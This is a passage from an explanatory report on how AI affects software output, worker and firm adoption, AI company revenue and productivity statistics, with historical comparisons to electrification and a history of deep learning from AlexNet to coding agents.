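| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Some of the increase in lines of code is probably padding, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. Padding doesn't explain why there were 2.5 times as many pull requests but only 1.3 times as many releases. That gap arises at the stages where people review the changes, combine them and decide what is ready for users.

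The comparison slightly exaggerates the loss. Agents that worked alone couldn't publish releases, so they add to the commit figure but not the release figure. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. People may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting increase of 23% in their commits. Busy periods could therefore account for part of the AI effect, but not most of it.

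They also estimated how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next. If output at one stage rises g times, their fitted values imply that output at the next stage rises

(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) times

Autocomplete multiplied the number of lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each of the five later stages gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. Even with unlimited lines of code, the formula would give only 1.59 times as many changed files and 1.09 times as many releases, because people's capacity to deal with the code would be the limit.

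If both exponents are −1, this becomes the bottleneck formula, where s is 0.75 and k is g. The version for software is stricter because it holds people's effort at the later stages fixed, whereas Amdahl's law lets workers move the time they save to the remaining tasks. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they fitted its two values to only five measured effects. The agents of 2025 did better than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code, because they also helped with later stages.

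Released software may still go unused. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, continuing an earlier decline. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor or people may have trouble finding them, but we can't tell which from these data.

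The gains may be different for company software, which doesn't appear in app stores. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

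Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

AI's share of the rise is less certain. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold rise to AI use by April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up with use. Their estimates of the average gain across all months after adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lowest aren't clearly different from zero. The gain was 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature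 projects.

The study by He and colleagues counted pull requests, but Demirer and colleagues found that large gains at that stage can shrink a great deal before release. So a doubling of pull requests at one company doesn't mean that its customers got twice as much useful software.

The two studies also disagree about why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their work declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the leading Claude models, then rose sharply with Opus 4.5, so the researchers credit better models more than practice. He and colleagues found that gains rose with each developer's accumulated use, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models. In their tests, an invented model release in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.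 A firm that starts late can catch up quickly if better models are the main cause, but it needs months of its own if the main cause is practice. All the data on developers predate Claude Fable 5 and the other models released since June 2026.

### Not knowing where a system fails

How much work checking takes depends on whether users can tell which answers need it. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the system can answer correctly. For questions between pylons, it guesses from the nearest ones, and its guesses are worst in the middle of long spans.

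Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A user who can accept an average of 6 metres should refuse to cross, although the bridge seems safe with its average of 5. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the long ones still make up 80% of the distance the user crosses. In the same way, a better model makes smaller errors on average but can still fail unexpectedly on a task that resembles one it does well.

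In the full model, pylons fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of distance, and q is the largest error at which using the system is still worthwhile. It is small for a surgeon and large for someone who wants ideas for a party. If a perfect answer is worth 1 and doing without AI is worth 0, the average value of using the system on every task is

1 − 1/R, where R = 3λq

Users who can't see where the gaps are should therefore adopt the system only if R is at least 1. At R = 0.8, they would lose 0.25 per task on average. Users who could see the likely error in advance would use the same system only where it was reliable enough and, by Gans's equations, would gain about 0.28 per task.

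This may be one reason why use can lag behind capability. While R is below 1, users who can't tell good answers from bad don't benefit from improvements to the model, because they still do better without it. Once R passes 1, they start using it for everything. A reliable warning about doubtful answers could make the model useful much sooner.

Making errors more predictable would also reduce the checking that limits gains in the bottleneck formula. If an AI system processes 100 invoices and gets five wrong, an accountant who doesn't know where the errors are has to check all 100. If she knows they occur only in the ten invoices in foreign currencies, she can check just those, so the system saves her far more time at the same error rate.

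A benchmark can also mislead an organisation if its mix of tasks differs from the organisation's own. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans shows that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are those the system handles worst. Suppose a system gets 90% of summaries and 50% of account reconciliations right, so it scores 70% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. It would get 58% of tasks right at a firm whose work is four-fifths reconciliations, and 82% at one whose work is four-fifths summaries. Gans recommends that developers publish scores for each kind of task so that buyers can calculate their own average.

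Gans doesn't test his theoretical model on data from firms. His result that AI stays uneven as it improves depends on new knowledge being added at random. Developers can look for the longest gaps and fill those first, which would make the system more even as well as better. Gans treats this as a separate kind of investment. But developers can only fill gaps they know about, and those may not include the failures that matter to a particular firm.

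### Redesigning work around the bottleneck

All these calculations assume that work stays organised as it is now. People who expect larger gains reply that firms will reorganise it. If writing code becomes quick and reviewing it is slow, a firm can automate the review or decide that some changes don't need one.

AI tools have already moved into later stages of software work. Autocomplete only helped people write code, but autonomous agents also open pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found that these agents increased developers' pull requests by 72% but their commits by only 34%, whereas the gains usually shrink from one stage to the next. They expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow if tools take over more of the stages that people still handle.

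The company that He and colleagues studied changed how it reviewed code. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold as the workforce and individual output grew, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company gave much of the work to AI review bots, and towards the end of the study it began to approve some changes automatically. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%.

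The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month. The combined figures suggest that for every 100 pull requests before, 11 of which had no human review, there were roughly 310 by April 2026, about 99 of which had none.

This kept work moving, and He and colleagues detected no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. Because the company also reached its target, this is the best evidence here that firms can get around a bottleneck.

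But their measures cover short periods and miss service failures, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with generous budgets and many new projects. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and its spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Automated review removes the bottleneck safely only if the bots catch the faults that people would have caught. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason for doubt, because its automated judge passed two to three times as many projects as human evaluators did. Software is easier to check than design work, but colleagues also learn how the system works by reviewing code, and they need that knowledge when something breaks that the tests didn't cover.

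## Adoption, revenue and productivity

The software company that doubled its merged pull requests had a generous budget and a technology chief who had set the target. An invention can raise a whole country's output only after many ordinary firms go through similar steps. Workers try the tool, firms adopt it, pay for it and reorganise work around it, and eventually each hour of work produces more. By the end of 2026, the United States had got much further with the early steps than with the late ones.

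### How many workers use AI, and for how long

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in its database, FRED. The share of employed adults who said they used generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% had used it for work in the previous week.

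The share of working time is far smaller. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports that generative AI assisted about 5.3% of all working hours in August 2026, down from 6.3% in the previous quarter. The economists calculate this from the days people used AI and the time they spent using it. Respondents choose from ranges, so a one-point change may be noise.

The survey also asks AI users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. People who don't use AI count as saving nothing, as FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains. The average saving in August was 2.1% of all hours, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. If all of it came from the assisted hours, then each of those hours did the work of

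(5.3 + 2.1) / 5.3 ≈ 1.4 hours

without AI. That is a useful gain, but it applies to a small part of the week, and it relies on people's guesses about their own speed. The programmers in METR's first trial guessed wrong.

A small group of workers gets most of the time savings from AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu et al., 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers didn't use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week. Those 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

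AI use is also limited within jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least half of workers use AI in 40% of occupations, but at least half of the people who do a given task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks. A typical user has found one or two things that AI does well and still does the rest of the job without it.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each one answers once every twelve weeks. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, bookkeeping and hiring (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

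Under the old question, about 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025, judging by a Federal Reserve note (2026). The first survey with the new question gave 17.3%. Joining the two series therefore makes AI use appear to nearly double in less than five months, but much of the increase came from the change in wording.

The new series is more useful. It rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order, asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" with a note that this was formerly called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

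The share of workers who use AI (45%) is higher than the share of firms that do (25%), partly because the Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size, and large firms are more likely to use AI. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Employees can also use a chatbot without the person who fills in the survey form knowing about it or counting it.

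Survey results also depend on who answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) points out that surveys of workers find more AI use in the US than in Europe, while surveys of firms find the opposite. Comparisons between surveys are therefore unreliable, and only changes within one survey that asks the same question each time are good evidence of growth.

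### What customers pay

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than use, because customers have to pay. The best figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October and November 2026 as it prepared to go public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $4.59 billion in all of 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The quarterly figures in the table come from Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) and *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report.

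| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | not given |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% |

More than half of the Fortune 500 each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in the year to September. But not all of Anthropic's revenue comes from ordinary office use. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

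OpenAI's figures are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the company's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also relies on an unnamed person. Both articles describe what OpenAI told its investors, so they aren't independent confirmations.

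The growth may have paused since then. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarter was running nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Annualised revenue is the current pace of sales extended over a year, and the $50 billion figure doesn't come from published accounts either.

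The two companies also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its $80 share on some such sales. This difference in accounting explains part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI.

A service can bring in revenue without covering its costs. OpenAI's reported operating loss was $10.9 billion in the quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Much of that spending may be on research for future models, but customers might buy less if prices had to cover all the costs.

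### AI revenue compared with wages

These sums are large for young companies, but small next to what employers pay people. In May 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 154 million jobs with an average wage of about $67,900 a year, which makes a total of roughly $10.5 trillion. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Most such work happens at a computer, so their estimate gives a fair approximation:

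0.46 × $10.5 trillion ≈ $4.8 trillion a year

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $108 billion a year. That is 2.2% of the wages for computer-based work in the United States.

The American share is actually lower, because both companies sell worldwide. Patel estimates that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If they earn $20 trillion, the companies' share is about 0.5%. Including Google, Microsoft and other sellers of AI would raise the share, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

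Spending on AI that is small relative to wages could still replace a larger share of labour. If an agent did a job for a tenth of the wage, spending equal to 2.2% of wages would replace 22% of the labour. Nothing close to that has happened yet. In the surveys, AI was used in about 5% of working hours, and only to assist workers.

The growth in this share is more striking than its level. The growth rates imply that the two companies took in about $4.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. By the same calculation, that was 0.4% of American computer-based wages, so the share rose more than fivefold over the following year.

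### Reorganised work and company profits

Buying an AI tool changes little if employees keep working as before. In May 2026 the St. Louis Fed asked firms in its region, which covers Arkansas and parts of six other states, how far they had got in adopting AI. At 34% of the firms, a small share of employees used AI tools regularly, and another 25% were still testing the tools (*New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*).

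Goldman Sachs found a similar gap in August among 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. About three-quarters of the users had no formal policy on how employees should use it. These owners chose to take a business course, so they are probably keener than most.

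Larger firms are further along in adopting AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. "Any effect" is a low standard, and managers may struggle to say what their profits would have been without AI. But if scaling up agents raised profits quickly, that share would probably have risen.

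About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. They themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so they may not have noticed what it did for their staff.

Workers are more positive. In a European Central Bank survey in June 2026, 56% of people who used AI at work said it helped them do more. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting its answers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Even when AI saves time, output rises only if people use that time for more work.

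### Output per hour

Labour productivity is the inflation-adjusted value of what businesses produce per hour worked. In the American economy outside farming, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 2.1% rise over the whole year, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a better guide because quarterly figures vary a great deal.

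Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023. That is too early for AI to have caused it, because ChatGPT was only a few weeks old and almost no firm had built anything around it.

The surveys of workers give a rough idea of how much AI could have added. Reported time savings rose from 1.6% of hours in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If people had used all of that time to produce more, AI would have added about

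0.6 / 1.75 years ≈ 0.3 percentage points a year

to productivity growth. This is worth having, since a country that grows 0.3 points faster for 20 years ends up about 6% richer. But it is too small to pick out in the official figures. When the Bureau revised its data in early 2026, the average growth rate since 2019 went from 2.0% to 2.2%, mostly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, it hadn't changed its estimates of output at all for the quarters with the largest revisions. Statisticians therefore can't confirm or rule out an AI effect of the size that workers report. They could rule out a very large one, such as a doubling of office workers' output.

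### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI's effects might appear in employment before productivity, because a firm can stop hiring juniors before it reorganises anything. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, was 19% below that of their peers. The same economists began this research in 2025 with payroll records from the company ADP.

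Rising interest rates are a rival explanation. The US central bank began to raise them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, often with cheap borrowed money, and then cut back. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in those same companies, so young programmers would have struggled to find work even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues addressed this in their 2025 work by comparing people within the same firm, so anything that hurt the whole firm would affect all of them. They also found that older workers in the exposed jobs had kept their positions. This makes interest rates less convincing as the full explanation, but doesn't rule them out. A firm that cancels long-term software projects needs fewer programmers but the same number of accountants, and the easiest way to shrink a team is to stop hiring beginners.

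Firms may also cut jobs because of what they think AI will do. The law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 European executives, lawyers and personnel managers, and 28% reported job cuts linked to "actual or anticipated" use of AI, up from 13% in 2025. A fall in junior hiring could therefore come before any useful automation, so it wouldn't prove that the work has been automated.

### Why a useful invention can take decades to pay off

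Economists have seen a similar gap between a technology's progress and its measured effect on productivity before. By 1987, American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity growth had slowed since the early 1970s. That year the growth economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", an observation that became known as Solow's paradox.

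In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared computers with electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until about 1920, and the large rise in manufacturing productivity came afterward.

The delay had much to do with the layout of the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and the whole system ran even if only one machine was in use. When factory owners first switched to electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

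The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, which made little sense while the old one still had years of use in it. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design the new factories. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves every job as it was has done something like replacing the steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the shafts.

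Computers seemed to follow the same course. American productivity growth picked up sharply in the mid-1990s, some years after Solow's remark, and stayed high for about a decade.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) add in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics mislead in a predictable way during such a change. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million worth of services a year. The firm then has ten of them spend a year rewriting procedures and training colleagues to work with AI. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten employees have made something valuable, but national accounts mostly ignore new procedures, although they record a new machine as an investment.

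The next year all 100 are back at their normal work, and the new procedures raise output to $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises 20%, although the firm produces only 8% more than it did at the start. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape. The three economists estimated that correcting for the hidden investment that accompanied computers made American productivity 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than in the official figures.

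The J-curve shows that flat statistics are compatible with a technology that will matter a great deal, but until the gains arrive, they are just as compatible with one that won't. The way to tell early is to look for the hidden investment. Large firms that are scaling up agents may well be making it. But most of the small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey hadn't written rules for using AI, so it is hard to believe that they have already made the investment needed for later gains.

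Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to the future of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate the invention of methods from the development of products, and both from adoption and diffusion. Methods can advance very quickly while the later stages take decades, because people, organisations and laws change slowly. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Products also have to become reliable through use in real settings, a process laboratories can't rush.

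### Patel's objection

Patel thinks this overrates the models. His December 2025 essay *Thoughts on AI progress* argues that people blame slow diffusion to avoid admitting that the models lack abilities. If AI systems worked like human employees, he wrote, they would spread very quickly, because firms would find them easier to take on than people. An AI employee could read all of the company's messages and documents in minutes, while a new hire needs months to learn how the company works.

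Hiring is also risky, because an employer learns only afterwards whether the person is any good. With AI, a firm can copy a worker that has already done the job well, so it knows exactly what it is getting. Yet despite the cost and risk of hiring people, American employers hired 5.4 million in September 2026 alone, and they didn't have to redesign their offices to do so. Patel reasons that the models can't do what those people do, because otherwise firms would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on them.

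The comparison with electricity does have this weakness. Factories had to change because electric motors are very different from steam engines. A drop-in remote worker would by definition fit into the job as it stands, with the same inbox and manager, so the employer would not have to reorganize the work.

Firms would still have some reasons to hesitate. A firm can sue or sack an employee who leaks customer data, but if an AI agent leaks it, the firm carries the blame alone. In some professions the law requires a licensed person to sign off on the work. Managers may not want to replace colleagues, and security departments may take months to approve any new software that reads the company's files. But these obstacles would mostly delay cautious firms. Their competitors would have a strong motive to adopt agents first, and the cautious firms would find it hard to ignore even a few successes.

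However, Patel's argument shows only that the AI systems of 2025 weren't like human employees, and Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed they were. Firms could buy systems that did parts of many jobs well and other parts badly. To use them, a firm has to split each job into the parts AI can do and the parts it can't, decide who checks the results and retrain its staff. That takes years, as it did with electric motors. Diffusion is therefore slow partly because the systems lack abilities, and the more they lack, the more a firm has to reorganise around them.

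### Data that would separate the two explanations

Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. If a firm kept the same model for a year and its gains kept growing, the cause would have to be learning and reorganisation. A jump in gains within weeks of a better model's release, with the same staff and procedures, would mean that the earlier model's ability had been the limit. Studies of programmers have produced conflicting results on this point.

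New firms are another useful test, because they have no old procedures to replace. If organisation is the main obstacle, start-ups founded in 2026 should need far fewer people than older competitors for the same work. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms, but that doesn't show whether they need fewer people. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but the company sells computing on a huge scale, so its revenue can grow with its data centres almost regardless of how much each employee does.

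The freelance market may be the quickest place to test whether AI agents' limited ability is what has held clients back from using them. A client who buys a 3D animation has no department to reorganise and can switch supplier for the next order. If ability was the obstacle, the agents' recent gains on the Remote Labor Index should bring a sharp fall in spending on freelancers for that kind of work within a year or so. If spending stays where it is, something else must matter, such as habit, the effort of writing a full brief or the trouble of checking the result.

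For now, the reasons people give point more towards the limited ability of AI tools. Many people already have access to these tools but use them little. Exame reports that the monitoring company ActivTrak analysed 443 million hours of computer work at 1,111 organisations and found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their time in AI tools. The Europeans who got no more done most often complained about having to check and correct AI's output. A firm can shorten the checking with better procedures, but it would need to check much less if the answers were reliable.

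Revenue growth also counts against the strongest form of the slow-diffusion argument. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from under 5% of factory power to half, whereas AI companies' revenue, as a share of wages for computer-based work, grew more than fivefold in one year. Large, cautious companies did much of the buying. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales partly because of its popular coding tool, according to PYMNTS' *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). So firms quickly found the money for products that worked well, as Patel would predict.

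Spending is only the middle step, and it can rise long before productivity does. Factory owners could buy a motor quickly and still wait years for the gains, and McKinsey's flat 37% suggests that many firms are now in that position. The slower growth of late 2026 is hard to interpret. OpenAI's sales were flat in October and November while its models improved. This could reflect a limit on how fast customers can absorb better models, but OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively. If it halved a price and customers used 50% more, its revenue would fall by a quarter even though customers were using AI more.

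## From AlexNet to AI agents: what each step added and how soon it was used

Chatbots have been in ordinary offices for about four years, too short a time to tell whether they will spread as slowly as electric motors did. Deep learning has a longer record, with several distinct steps since 2012. Companies turned some of those steps into popular products within months, while others took a decade or more.

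### AlexNet and the ImageNet competition

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers held a yearly competition for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds and kitchen tools. The main score was the top-5 error rate, the share of photographs for which the correct class wasn't among the program's five best guesses.

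The winning programs in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet challenges had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. Their designers chose in advance which visual features the programs would use. One common procedure summarised the directions of the edges in each small patch of a photograph, and a learning program then used those summaries to classify the photograph. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep neural network that learned features directly from the pixels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports an error rate of 16.4% for AlexNet, or 15.3% with extra training images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

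AlexNet is a convolutional network, so it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, moved along a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 200 and 200, gives 0, 190 and 190, so it responds where dark meets bright. AlexNet's filters came from training rather than from human design. Later layers combined the edges and colours that the first layer detected into larger patterns.

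Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights. A layer of 1,000 units, each with a separate weight for every value in a 224 × 224 colour image, would need about 150 million, more than twice the 60 million in all of AlexNet.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards built for video games. Such cards do thousands of multiplications at once, which suits both games and neural networks. The network had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training photographs, so it could easily have memorised the photographs. To prevent this, the researchers switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so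 that no unit could depend on particular others.

Little of this was new. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had been training convolutional networks on graphics cards since at least 2006, and that some networks from 2010 were about as deep as AlexNet. Speech recognition researchers were moving to deep learning before the 2012 competition. Sevilla and colleagues therefore date the deep learning era from 2010.

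AlexNet beat the best existing methods by ten percentage points on a large public test. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), Hinton and two other neural network pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later said that mainstream computer vision had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before AlexNet. AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in 2012. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all did.

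The result also changed what researchers spent their time on. Expertise in designing visual features lost much of its value, and a team could hope to improve its results with a larger network, more examples and more graphics cards. The method carried over to other subjects because little in it was specific to photographs. It also reached the public quickly. Google bought the Toronto team's company in early 2013 and that May launched a photo search that used a similar network, where an irrelevant photograph in the results did no harm.

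### From games to agents

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so a brute-force search six moves ahead would have to examine 250⁶, or about 240 trillion, positions. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. With five suggestions per turn, the same search would cover 5⁶, or 15,625, positions. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

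In 2017 DeepMind built systems that didn't need records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its rules alone, and AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, trained separately for each game. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game which, unlike those board games, has hidden information and continuous action. But it played with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. All these systems depended on a simulator in which they could play millions of games. Nobody had one for office work, and none of the systems became an ordinary commercial product.

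The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in June 2017, is a network design for text. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer lets every word draw on other words directly, through a mechanism called attention. In simplified notation, the weight that word i gives to word j is

w(i, j) = e^s(i, j) / Σₖ e^s(i, k)

Here s is a learned score for how relevant one word is to another, and the sum runs over all the words that word i can draw on. In "The bank raised its rate because it feared inflation", "it" might score 2 for "bank" and 0 for "rate". If those were the only two words, "bank" would get 88% of the weight. A transformer can process all the words of a text at once during training, so it uses graphics cards far better than its predecessors did.

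OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a much larger transformer, trained to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in web pages and books. It had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Users could show it two or three examples of a new task, such as turning notes into sentences, and it would often do the next one. But it had trouble following plain instructions, because a web page that contains a question doesn't always continue with an answer.

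OpenAI fixed much of this by training on human feedback. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning made the first model more likely to give answers that the second rated highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used the same approach.

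Reasoning models added long chains of written steps. OpenAI reported that o1, which it previewed in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Agents then put such models in a loop with tools. Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025, reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and uses any error messages to try again.

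The compute figures in the table are rounded and mostly come from Epoch AI or the developers.

| Date | System | What was new | What it built on | Training compute (FLOP) | What it still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet | Learned visual features from pixels on a large scale | Convolutional networks, ImageNet, graphics cards | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Anything except classify photographs |
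| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Search guided by learned judgement | Convolutional networks, human games | about 10²¹ | Play any game except Go |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Attention instead of word-by-word reading | Translation networks | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Much beyond translation |
| Late 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Learning from self-play alone | AlphaGo | 1.5 × 10²³ (AlphaGo Zero) | Work without exact rules |
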